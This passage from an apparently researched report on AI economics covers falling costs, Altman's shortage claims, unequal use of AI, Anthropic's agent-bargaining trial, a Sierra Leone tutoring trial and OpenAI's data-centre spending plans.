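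Independent estimates are mostly much lower. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year, which would be 11- to 32-fold over 18 months. Gundlach and colleagues also get 5- to 10-fold a year, and describe progress as closer to 10-fold than 1,000-fold. Their plausible range on GPQA-Diamond is 2.4- to 11.5-fold a year, and on a software engineering test they have too little data to be sure that costs fell at all.

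| What got cheaper | Fall per year | Fall over 18 months at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's hard problem | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| GPT-4's score on science questions, per token (Epoch AI) | 40-fold | 250-fold |
| Highest scores on GPQA-Diamond (Gundlach and colleagues) | 31-fold | 170-fold |
| A given score on competition mathematics (Gundlach and colleagues) | 12-fold | 40-fold |
| A given score on GPQA-Diamond (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5.3-fold | 12-fold |
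| Lowest scores on GPQA-Diamond (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.7-fold | 2.2-fold |

Some measures come close to Altman's figure or exceed it. In data Epoch AI published in 2025, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and 21 months later a small model, Phi 4, beat its score on GPQA-Diamond for $0.12. But these are prices per token, and newer models often write many more tokens to reach an answer. Epoch AI has since called that dataset less than ideal evidence, both for this reason and because developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

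OpenAI's own claim for Luna is also far more modest than Altman's. It says Luna matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task, a 17-fold fall. Before the July cut, the figure would have been about 30%, or roughly a 3-fold fall.

A thousandfold drop in a year and a half is far too high an estimate of how fast AI in general gets cheaper. Altman may still be right about the problem he had in mind, which he did not name. The price of difficult work falls fastest, so the drop would be unusually large for a question that o1 could barely answer. He was also talking about cost, which OpenAI knows and outsiders can only infer from prices.

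### The best model can cost more while tokens get cheaper

Epoch AI imagines a task that only a $50,000 run of the best model can do today. Even a 10-fold fall in price each year would bring the cost down to $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. People without much money would have to wait, but not for long. Epoch AI thinks the fall may slow, because very small models may never make good agents and heavily distilled ones tend to be brittle outside the tests.

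The cost of using the best model has gone up. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on each test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even while token prices fall. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as many, the best result costs 10 times more. The estimate is based on only five to seven record-holding models per test, so the exact rate is uncertain.

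Willison's favourite test shows the same thing on a small scale. He asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 89 cents and GPT-6 Astra's cost 63, even though the newer model's tokens were 20% cheaper, so it must have used about 75% more of them. Two settings lower, the newer model's drawing cost 12 cents and the older model's cost 18. OpenAI also reports a saving on professional work, where GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on one test at less than a third of the cost, according to Rojas. The cost of the best results therefore does not rise with every release, but a customer who wants the most from a model may pay several times what an ordinary user of the same model pays.

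Customers seem to have spent much of the saving on better models. Andrey Fradkin, an economist at Amazon, found that the average price people paid per token stayed fairly flat while the price of a given level of model ability fell, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025).

Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the cost of using the best models keeps rising, access may concentrate among a smaller group of users and organisations with large budgets. Altman's warning is very similar, but he blamed a shortage of chips. The rise the researchers describe comes from how much computing the best answers take, so it could continue even if chips were plentiful. More data centres would help by making each hour of chip time cheaper, but the cost of a top answer would still rise if the hours it needs grew faster than the price of each hour fell.

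### When cheaper tokens bring the shortage back

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. The same could happen with AI if each answer needs fewer chips but people ask for so many more answers that the data centres fill up again.

Whether they do depends on the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly buyers respond to price. Call it ε. If tokens become k times cheaper, people use about k^ε times as many. If they became cheaper because each one takes k times less chip time, the total chip time that people need changes by a factor of

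k^ε ÷ k = k^(ε − 1)

With an elasticity of exactly 1, the extra use cancels the saving. If tokens become 10 times cheaper, people need 37% less chip time than before at an elasticity of 0.8, 26% more at 1.1, and more than three times as much at 1.5.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the elasticity from records of how developers use models on Microsoft's cloud and on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. They found values just above 1 and concluded that the scope for a Jevons effect was limited. On that evidence, efficiency gains create about enough new demand to use the chips they free, but not much more.

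Their estimate is preliminary and covers only the short run. When prices fall, a company can soon run its existing software more often, but designing a product that depends on cheap tokens takes longer. An executive at Replit, which makes coding tools, says on OpenAI's page that Luna is making products possible that his company hadn't expected to build for a long time. He is a customer praising a supplier, but his account suggests how the long-run response to lower prices could exceed the short-run one.

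A price cut that comes out of the seller's profit is more likely to bring back the shortage, because it attracts new use without freeing any chips. If demand for Luna had an elasticity of 1.1, an 80% price cut would lead people to use about 5.9 times as many tokens. If each token took only 30% less chip time, Luna would need about four times as many chips as before. Some of that use would move over from Sol or Terra and free chips there, so the effect on OpenAI as a whole would be smaller.

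Demand can also grow for reasons other than price, such as better agents. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock of chips grows at about that rate, and better models and software triple what each chip can do each year, the amount of work of a given quality they can handle grows about 7.5-fold a year. The shortage gets worse only if demand grows faster than that. Such fast growth may be possible, since one company can decide to run thousands of agents overnight.

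Whether a full data centre is bad for people with little money depends on where the new use comes from. If it comes from people who could not afford AI before, access has widened. If it comes mostly from large companies' agents, those companies may bid the price back up, as the ten affluent buyers did in the market of one hundred users.

### Open-weight models

A buyer who can't afford the leading companies' prices may be able to use an open-weight model instead. Demirer and colleagues found that these models cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured ability.

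The gap has probably narrowed since then for the cheapest models. A 90% discount on Luna's launch price would make it $0.10 and $0.60. The July cut brought Luna's price down to twice that level, and GPT-6 Luna's standard price of $0.10 and $0.50 is slightly below it. For the most expensive models, the same discount on GPT-6.2 Astra's price would give $0.80 and $4, but only if there were an open-weight model as good as Astra.

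Open-weight models usually reach a given ability later than closed ones. In October 2026, the best open-weight model in computer security, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best on several general tests, according to *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Last year's best model at a tenth of the price is a very good substitute for someone who needs help with a contract or a school essay, but a worse one for a firm defending its computers against attackers who have this year's best model.

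These models also help people who never use them, because other sellers must charge less to compete. Altman acknowledged this competition at the summit, saying that the United States led on the most capable models but China led on open source and on the cheapest use of models about two generations old.

Open-weight models still need chips. The companies that host them rent GPUs in the same market as everyone else, and their thin profit margins leave little room to absorb higher rents. Suppose rent makes up 80% of a host's costs. A 38% increase, like the one in the winter of 2025–26, would raise its total costs by about 30%, and a model that sold for $0.30 per million tokens might then sell for $0.39, which would still be cheap. But if every GPU provider is sold out, the host can't take on more customers at any price. Running the model at home instead means buying a graphics card and memory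 during a memory shortage.

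## Free ChatGPT and heavy users: who uses AI, and how much

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, which counts against the claim that a shortage would leave AI to the rich. Chips were scarce for much of 2026, yet the number of users kept growing. But by then OpenAI's researchers were using AI worth thousands of dollars a day, far more than any free user could.

### A billion users, most of them on the free plan

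Friar said OpenAI had more than one billion active users and two million business customers by 31 July 2026, but she didn't say whether "active" meant weekly or monthly. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the ChatGPT app alone had reached a billion monthly users in May, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*.

ChatGPT also grew on the stricter measure of weekly users, from 900 million in late February, as CTV News reports, to close to a billion in late July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). During some of those months, H100s rented by the hour were sold out and GitHub was turning away new subscribers. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025, and CTV News mentions growing competition. OpenAI was trying to attract more free users during a chip shortage, so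 it was not leaving AI to the rich.

Friar didn't say how many users pay, but OpenAI's revenue gives a rough upper limit. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $40 billion in July, with more than half from businesses, which leaves less than $20 billion from individuals. If that all came from $20 monthly plans, there would be at most 83 million subscribers, or 8% of a billion users. Cheaper plans would allow more subscribers, but even at an average of $5 a month, no more than a third of users could be paying.

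OpenAI offers individuals four plans: Free, Go, Plus and Pro. It launched Go, the cheapest paid plan, in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, and that November began offering a year of it there for free. This helps people who can't afford Plus, but customers who come to rely on Go may have to pay for it or give it up when the free year ends.

OpenAI can afford to offer free access because ordinary questions take little computing power. Someone who asks ten questions a day, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, would use about 48 cents of AI a month at GPT-5.6 Luna's list price after the July cut. A billion such people would use $5.8 billion of AI a year, about a seventh of OpenAI's annualised revenue in July. Long conversations and better models cost more, but OpenAI's own costs are probably below its list prices.

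Advertising can cover some of this cost. On the same assumptions, covering all of it would take about $6 a year in advertising revenue from each free user. That seems achievable in rich countries, where advertisers pay more to reach people. It is harder in poor ones, so a free plan funded entirely by local advertising would probably be worse in Sierra Leone than in Sweden. OpenAI can make up the difference with money from elsewhere, and has a reason to, since some free users will later subscribe.

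### Income and chatbot use in the United States

Although ChatGPT has a free version, Americans with higher incomes are more likely to use AI chatbots. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% said yes, including 41% of people with lower incomes and 66% of people with upper incomes. For a family of three, Pew counts an income below about $51,900 a year as lower and one above about $155,600 as upper, after adjusting for the local cost of living.

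Pew also asked about devices that people have to buy and found smaller gaps, so price may not explain the 25-point gap.

| Share of US adults, February 2026 | Lower income | Middle income | Upper income | Gap, upper to lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use an AI chatbot | 41% | 49% | 66% | 25 points |
| Have a smart speaker | 27% | 37% | 46% | 19 points |
| Have a smartwatch | 31% | 39% | 47% | 16 points |
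| Have a smart thermostat that uses AI | 7% | 11% | 22% | 15 points |
| Have heard nothing at all about chatbots | 20% | 10% | 4% | −16 points |

Among Americans, chatbot use varies more with income than smartwatch use does, even though a chatbot can be free and a smartwatch can cost hundreds of dollars. Something other than the price of AI must explain much of the income gap in chatbot use.

Awareness explains some of the gap in chatbot use between income groups. A fifth of lower-income people had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income people. If none of these people use chatbots, the share of users among those who have heard of them is about 51% for lower-income people and 69% for upper-income people. That narrows the gap from 25 points to about 18. But awareness partly depends on other things, such as whether someone's colleagues use ChatGPT.

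Work probably explains much of the rest. Thirty-eight percent of employed adults used chatbots for work tasks, and well-paid jobs more often involve writing, analysis or programming. A cleaner can open the same free app as a lawyer but has far fewer occasions to use it at work. Employers of well-paid staff may also pay for the better plans.

Chatbot use varies even more with age than with income. Among adults under 30, 66% used chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and older. The free plan costs both groups the same, and many older people are better off than people in their twenties, so a 43-point gap can arise without the price of AI causing it.

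Gottfried and colleagues also asked people who did not use chatbots why. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, privacy for 54%, doubts about accuracy for 45%, and not knowing how to use them for 29%. Cost was not among the options, so the survey can't show how many people would have chosen it. Price can also discourage people indirectly, because someone who has only seen the free version, or who keeps running into its limits, may reasonably decide that AI isn't very interesting.

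Second-hand evidence suggests that AI use also rises with education. The marketing firm Digital Applied (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, which found that 57% of people had used generative AI for personal purposes, compared with 67% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. If about two in five adults have a degree, the rate among everyone else was about 50%. This gap is smaller than the one Pew found by income, perhaps because Brookings left out use at work.

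Pew's figures show how unequal AI use already was when anyone with a phone and an internet connection could try a chatbot for free. The fieldwork ended on 23 February, before most of the new limits on AI subscriptions, so the figures can't show whether the worst months of the shortage drove poorer people away.

### Growth in poorer countries

ChatGPT has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which measures growth in weekly users since July 2023. Growth was also fastest in countries that score low on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. OpenAI says it has kept offering cheap access there through its Free and Go plans.

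These are relative figures, and relative growth is easy from a low base. If use rises from 1% to 10% of adults in a poor country and from 10% to 40% in a rich one, it has grown tenfold in the poor country and only fourfold in the rich one, but the gap has widened from 9 percentage points to 30. OpenAI's data show that poorer countries are not being shut out, but can't show whether they are catching up.

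Language seems to be less of a barrier to using AI than it once was. More than half of ChatGPT's active adult users now write mainly in a language other than English, and the languages whose share grew most were Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese. Sharp and colleagues think ChatGPT spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries partly because people can use it in ordinary language, without the technical skill that earlier AI tools required. However, OpenAI's figures measure only use, so they don't show whether ChatGPT answers as well in Burmese as in English.

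OpenAI also estimated users' gender from their first names. Worldwide, people with typically female names now account for most use, but use was most heavily male in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. Because the free plan is open to both men and women, the likelier causes are differences in phone ownership, internet access, free time and schooling. Cheaper tokens would do little about any of these, and the memory shortage may widen the gap in phone ownership by raising the price of cheap phones.

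OpenAI leaves out countries where ChatGPT is not available. People there may use other companies' models, but they could not legally use ChatGPT however far OpenAI cut its prices.

### $2,400 a day

Some people use far more AI than others. By November 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, as much as a $20 monthly plan would cost over ten years, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The heaviest users among the researchers used as much as $23,000 a day, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

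These amounts are recent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the first report in the series, published in September, put the median in mid-August at a little over $600 a day and the 90th percentile at more than $7,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found that the value of researchers' use was recently growing at about that rate, which is roughly in line with a fourfold increase by November.

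| User | AI used per day | Over 22 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Ten short questions a day to GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.6 cents | 35 cents |
| Median OpenAI researcher, mid-August 2026 | over $600 | over $13,200 |
| OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile, mid-August 2026 | over $7,000 | over $154,000 |
| Median OpenAI researcher, November 2026 report | $2,400 | $52,800 |
| Heaviest-using OpenAI researchers, November 2026 report | up to $23,000 | up to $506,000 |

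At list prices, one median researcher uses as much AI in a day as 150,000 people who each ask ten short questions.

Because of agents, counting chatbot accounts shows very little about where most of the tokens go. By mid-August, OpenAI's research department was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents in Codex also produced 99.8% of the tokens that models wrote for OpenAI's staff each week, according to Friar.

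Most AI users outside OpenAI still don't use agents. According to Sacra, the company's coding and work products had 20 million weekly users in mid-August, about 2% of the billion people who use its models. This is a rough measure of heavy use, since some of these users probably run only one small job a week, and it excludes people who use other companies' agents.

The comparison with a $20 plan is inexact because OpenAI's researchers don't pay list prices, the AI costs OpenAI less to produce than it would charge a customer, and a $20 subscriber may get more than $20 worth of tokens. But when customers are waiting for capacity, OpenAI can't sell the tokens it uses itself, so the list price is a fair guide to the revenue it gives up.

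The researchers use so much AI because their employer thinks the work is worth it, so although they may well be rich, they are not "rich people" in Altman's sense. OpenAI's staff are a useful test because none of them has to pay. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, median use, measured in tokens that models wrote, rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026. Even among researchers, the 90th percentile in August was more than eleven times the median. Differences in jobs and habits can make use very unequal even when users pay nothing.

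A researcher who uses 150,000 times as much AI as somebody with a few questions doesn't get proportionally more benefit, because some of the $2,400 pays for failed attempts. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person several hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models.

### When a strong agent bargains with a weak one

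Unequal AI matters most when people's agents bargain against each other. Anthropic tested this in *Project Deal* (2026) with 69 of its employees. Each employee got a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then haggled for them, without human intervention, over real goods that included a snowboard and a broken folding bicycle.

The researchers ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Opus. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted for the actual exchange, and participants did not know which run counted until afterwards.

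People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. When an Opus agent sold an item in one mixed run and a Haiku agent sold it in the other, the Opus agent got $3.64 more on average. The same buyer paid $65 for the bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Across all 161 items that sold at least twice, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its owner roughly 12% to 13% of the price.

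Telling the agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Users could not make up for a weaker model by giving it tougher instructions.

Participants also seemed not to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Haiku's and Opus's deals almost identically, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku. Anthropic takes this as a warning that people with worse agents may not realise they are losing out. The preferences are weak evidence for that, since chance could easily produce a split as uneven as 17–11, but the fairness scores support it.

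Sixty-nine volunteers from one AI company trading with colleagues are not a typical market. A landlord or an insurer would have more at stake and might instruct its agents to exploit every weakness. On the other hand, most shops still charge everyone the same price, and bus fares are fixed, so a better agent would make no difference there. If negotiation by agents becomes common, a 12% difference would matter a lot to a low-income family. On $5,000 of negotiated purchases a year, it would come to about $600, more than twice the annual cost of a $20-a-month plan.

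That sum also shows how a paid plan can become hard to refuse. A family that doesn't want better AI for its own sake might still have to buy it because the other side has it. Once everyone has upgraded, they are all paying the AI companies and nobody has an advantage.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: a baseline service that would give everyone a reasonably good agent, and a system of credentials that would let an agent deal only with agents of similar ability. Credentials might work among people selling used bicycles. They would help a tenant less, because the tenant has to deal with the landlord's agent whatever its ability and may have no other flat to choose from.

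The paper is less pessimistic about agents overall. Online platforms already have great power over their users, and an agent that compares offers for its owner could reduce that power. Similarly, Sharp and colleagues suggest that agents could fill in forms and claim public benefits for people who now miss out because the paperwork is too hard. Someone who has never been able to afford a lawyer or an accountant may gain a lot from a mediocre agent, even if a richer person has a much better one.

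But people with few alternatives are also likely to depend on AI most. Sharp and colleagues point out that this leaves them more exposed when a service fails or gets worse. If an agent stops working, a rich user can call an accountant, while someone who relied on a free agent to deal with the benefits office may miss the deadline.

### The same tutor, with different gains

A trial in Sierra Leone shows how much wider access to AI can help and why it may not close gaps. Google DeepMind tested Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of its Gemini app, in a trial of 1,763 students in 48 classrooms at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the mathematics classes to use the tutor, while the others had ordinary lessons. Teachers got five to six hours of training and stayed in charge of the class while students worked with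 the AI in pairs.

After eight weeks, students in the AI classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher in mathematics than students in other classes, according to Google DeepMind (2026). The company equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. In classes where teachers used the tutor for about half their lessons, it reports gains equivalent to 1.8 to 2.5 years. The second range is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly choose which teachers would use the tutor most, and those teachers may already have been better or more enthusiastic.

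The students who were already stronger gained the most. Suppose the stronger half of a class gained 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and the weaker half gained 0.17. The average gain would be 0.26, close to the real one, but the gap between the halves would have grown by 0.18, even though every student had the same tutor for the same number of lessons.

Whether this counts as more inequality depends on whom one compares. Children in Port Loko, the district where the trial took place, have far fewer advantages than children in London or Boston. If the tutor helps all the Port Loko children learn more, it may narrow the gap with richer countries while widening the gap within the classroom. It would be odd to withhold the tutor to keep the classroom gap from widening, though a good teacher might use some of the time it saves to help the students who are falling behind.

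AI does not always help the strongest users most. Sharp and colleagues cite studies of individual companies in which AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced staff. The difference may depend on what the user has to contribute. A new employee can perform more like an experienced one by sending a reply that the AI has drafted, whereas a student has to understand an AI tutor's explanation to benefit from it. Agents could help either stronger or weaker users more, since they do more of the work themselves but need someone to set them a sensible task and recognise a bad result.

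### Shut out, or further behind

These figures count against Altman's warning if it means that only the rich will have AI. Nearly a billion people were using ChatGPT each week during a shortage of computing power, and most of them paid nothing. Many people still don't use AI, but the evidence suggests that in the United States this is mainly because of their jobs, their age, and a lack of awareness or interest. In poorer countries, the main reason is probably limited access to phones and the internet.

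The figures fit much better if Altman means that the rich, especially rich companies, will have far more and better AI than everyone else. That gap is already huge and has been growing quickly. Price is one cause, because a $20 subscriber can't buy what a company gives its researchers. But OpenAI's departments used very different amounts of AI even though none of their staff paid for it, so a wide gap would remain even if agents were free.

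Access could still get worse for free users. OpenAI can cut the free allowance at any time, and chips that serve free users probably earn less than chips that run agents for businesses. If companies' agents keep using more capacity, free users may get fewer questions a day and weaker answers long before they lose ChatGPT altogether. A count of active users would not show this decline, because someone who gets one poor answer a week counts as much as a researcher running a dozen agents.

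## OpenAI's data centres: what flooding the market would take

OpenAI is building on an enormous scale, but much more slowly than Altman's talk of flooding the market suggests. Its plan for 2030 works out at a new gigawatt roughly every nine weeks. Altman's stated goal is one a week, which would cost $2.6 trillion a year by one bank's estimate. Besides money, data centres need parts that are in short supply, workers who take years to train, and the consent of neighbours, who increasingly don't want them.

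### Stargate and the first site

OpenAI announced Stargate, its main building programme, with SoftBank and Oracle at the White House in January 2025, at a planned cost of $500 billion. Eighteen months later, the programme faced serious risks and had yet to show that it could become working infrastructure, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a trade publication's report.

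OpenAI originally aimed for 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2029. In *Stargate Community* (2026), published in January, it said it was "well beyond halfway to that goal in planned capacity". Planned capacity can include sites where construction has barely started.

The first site, in Abilene, Texas, was already running by then. Altman told the BlackRock summit that OpenAI was using it to train what he hoped would be the best model in the world. In Rev's transcript, he describes a researcher typing a single command and an "unbelievable number of GPUs" starting work on one computation. He also said that a "crazy weather event", worse than the builders had planned for, had stopped work at the site for a while, and that the project had faced supply chain problems. He was pleasantly surprised by how well the many organisations involved had worked together under pressure.

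Abilene also shows why gigawatts are an imperfect measure of how much AI computing power reaches the market. Chips that are training the next model aren't available to answer users' questions. The new model may later make answers better or cheaper, but until then a company can double its computing power and have little more to sell.

### How much is running, and how much is promised

OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of compute in 2025. Its partners are developing more sites in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio, and OpenAI usually rents them. In New Mexico, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, which projects that the site will have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028.

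The biggest of these projects is in Pike County, Ohio, at a former uranium plant. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease there with SB Energy, a SoftBank company that will build, own and run the campus. OpenAI expects it to provide about 8 gigawatts for computers, with the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the rest by 2032, if the permits, environmental reviews and financing come through.

OpenAI still appears to be expanding in Texas, despite earlier reports of a dropped expansion there. Vantage Data Centers is well into building a campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County. On 19 November its power supplier received a permit for 2,582 megawatts of gas engines on the site, replacing an earlier permit for 709 megawatts, according to Thomas (2026) in the Cleanview newsletter.

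OpenAI has also committed to using chips from specific companies. In August Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said OpenAI had committed to large deployments of Nvidia systems through 2030. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) puts these at about 12 gigawatts. In November OpenAI took another 457 megawatts of capacity for six years, this time with AMD chips (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Parekh reports that OpenAI told investors in April it planned to have 30 gigawatts in total by 2030.

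| Capacity | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 GW | OpenAI's compute in 2025 | Running |
| 2.6 GW | On-site gas power for Shackelford County, Texas | Permitted, campus under construction |
| 0.46 GW | AMD capacity from TensorWave | Contracted for six years |
| 8 GW | Pike County, Ohio | Leased, due 2028–2032 |
| 10 GW | Stargate's original US goal | Planned for 2029 |
| 12 GW | Nvidia systems for OpenAI | Promised through 2030 |
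| 30 GW | OpenAI's total | Planned for 2030 |
| 52 GW | One year at a gigawatt a week | Long-term goal |

These figures can't be added together. The Ohio campus will hold only Nvidia equipment, so some of the 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems may well go into the 8 gigawatts of buildings there.

Going from 1.9 gigawatts to 30 in five years means growing by about 74% a year, which is slower than in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year. If efficiency gains also tripled the output of each gigawatt every year, then each year OpenAI could handle about five times as much work as the year before. That might flood the market if demand grew threefold a year, but would leave a shortage if demand grew tenfold.

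### Turbines, transformers and electricians

A data centre needs all its parts before it can run. If a builder has chips for 10 gigawatts, transformers for 8 and turbines for 6, only 6 gigawatts can operate, and buying more chips won't help.

Gas turbines drive the generators that make electricity, and transformers change its voltage so that it can travel along power lines and enter buildings safely. Altman told the summit that the bottleneck kept changing, from turbines to transformers to the factories that make memory, which was also scarce for phones and home computers. He was confident that the world could eventually generate enough power from gas, solar and nuclear energy, but less sure about the next few years.

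Builders can sometimes avoid one of these limits. The permit in Shackelford County allows 620 gas engines of about 4 megawatts each. Using many small engines may let the campus start without waiting for large turbines or a big grid connection, though neighbours would then have several hundred engines nearby.

OpenAI is also trying to depend less on other companies' chips. In June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, an inference chip developed with Broadcom. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) presents it as an answer to the mismatch between supply and demand, since a chip designed around OpenAI's own models can do more work per watt. Altman had told the summit that it would be "deployed at scale by the end of this year". But by July the plan was for only a small prototype deployment at the end of 2026, with larger numbers between 2027 and 2029, according to 虎嗅's *Anthropic进入定制AI芯片研发阶段*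 (2026), a Chinese-language report. Jalapeño therefore did little to ease the 2026 shortage.

Much of this supply chain is outside the United States. The National (2026) reports that when Altman was asked in February about the industry's biggest obstacles, he named "some sort of global destabilisation, mega supply chain disruption". In March he said he couldn't overstate how much the dependence on this supply chain scared him.

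Altman thought more skilled workers would help wherever the limit happened to be. For that reason, on the morning of the summit, OpenAI announced an agreement with North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of construction unions, to jointly expand the training of people who build power plants, transmission lines and data centres. Altman said some campuses had 10,000 people at work on them. OpenAI expects the Ohio campus to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years, and a separate memorandum with the unions covers that campus.

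Training will take time to help, because an apprentice electrician usually needs four or five years to qualify. Most of those who began in 2026 will qualify too late for the sites due in 2028, though they could help finish the Ohio site. Until then, data centres will draw electricians from other work, and people who need a house rewired may have to wait longer or pay more. The agreement also gives OpenAI an ally in places where many residents oppose data centres, which may matter as much to the company as the training.

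### The cost of a gigawatt a week

In 2025 analysts at the bank Citi estimated that each gigawatt of computing capacity costs $50 billion, including chips, energy infrastructure and construction. Nenni, in *OpenAI would have to spend over $1 trillion*, reposts a news report of their calculations. A gigawatt a week is 52 a year, so Altman's goal would cost

52 × $50 billion = $2.6 trillion a year

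That is 65 times OpenAI's annualised revenue in July 2026. Altman had always expected the goal to take years. It was still his plan in the summer of 2026, according to Colossus, which interviewed him on its podcast.

The physical scale is as daunting as the cost. Twenty-six gigawatts is nearly what New York State uses at its summer peak, and OpenAI would have to add about twice the state's peak demand every year. That would mean completing a campus as large as the one planned in Ohio every eight weeks, when the Ohio campus alone will take six years to build.

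Citi's rate is only a rough guide to what such a programme would cost, because orders on that scale would drive up the price of turbines, transformers and labour, while mass production might make other parts cheaper. Parekh was still using the figure "$50 billion plus" in September 2026.

Most of the money goes on computing. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant for the Ohio campus and $4.2 billion on transmission lines. That is about $4.7 billion for each of the campus's 8 gigawatts of computers, or 9% of Citi's $50 billion. The campus will hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

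This helps explain why AI companies will pay so much for quick power. Suppose a gigawatt of chips costs $30 billion and stays useful for five years. If the chips sit without electricity for a year, their owner loses about $6 billion of their value, more than the cost of the whole power supply. A company with that much at stake can outbid almost anyone for a turbine, including a utility that wants it for ordinary customers.

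### Did OpenAI cut its spending by more than half?

In November 2025 Altman wrote of "commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years", as ITPro reported. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend around $600 billion in total on compute by 2030. Futurism called this "well under half" of the original commitment and a "massive downshift".

The two figures cover different periods. The $1.4 trillion was planned over eight years from November 2025, which runs to 2033, three years beyond the newer target. Spread evenly, it comes to $175 billion a year, or $875 billion for 2026 to 2030. On that basis OpenAI cut its planned spending by 31%, not 57%. If it had always meant to spend more in the later years, the cut was smaller, and there may have been none.

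The $1.4 trillion and the February figure may also cover different things. The $1.4 trillion included a $300 billion deal with Oracle and the $500 billion Stargate project, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. But the Oracle deal is part of Stargate in the report that Nenni reposts, so a total that included both in full would count some money twice. Partners also pay for part of Stargate, while the February figure was for OpenAI's spending on compute alone.

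The plan has since grown again. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a company presentation from July puts compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. She warns that some of the increase may come from including infrastructure. Parekh gives a separate forecast for compute alone, which rose from $665 billion to about $750 billion during 2026. That 13% increase is better evidence that OpenAI raised its plans, because both numbers seem to measure the same thing.

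| When | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Eight years | Commitments, including projects with partners |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | To 2030 | Compute |
| July 2026 | about $856 billion | 2026–2030 | Compute and infrastructure |
| September 2026 | about $750 billion | To 2030 | Compute |

The July total is almost the same as five years' worth of the original $1.4 trillion, if that spending is spread evenly. The February announcement may have calmed investors, but OpenAI did not abandon its building programme.

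### Endless shortage, or a glut in two years

Altman's later remarks seem to conflict. At Stanford in June 2026, he expected the shortage to last as long as AI keeps improving, because demand might outgrow even the large supply of hardware on its way. When asked what he would study if he were a student again, he chose ways to make inference cheaper and more plentiful, according to 李.

In July Altman said there might be too much computing power within two years. *AI算力过剩，只会发生在这三种情况下*, a short item on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives two ways this could happen. Models could become so capable and efficient that they can do more than people know how to use, or progress could stall and leave costs too high. According to the item, any lack of demand would ultimately be a matter of price.

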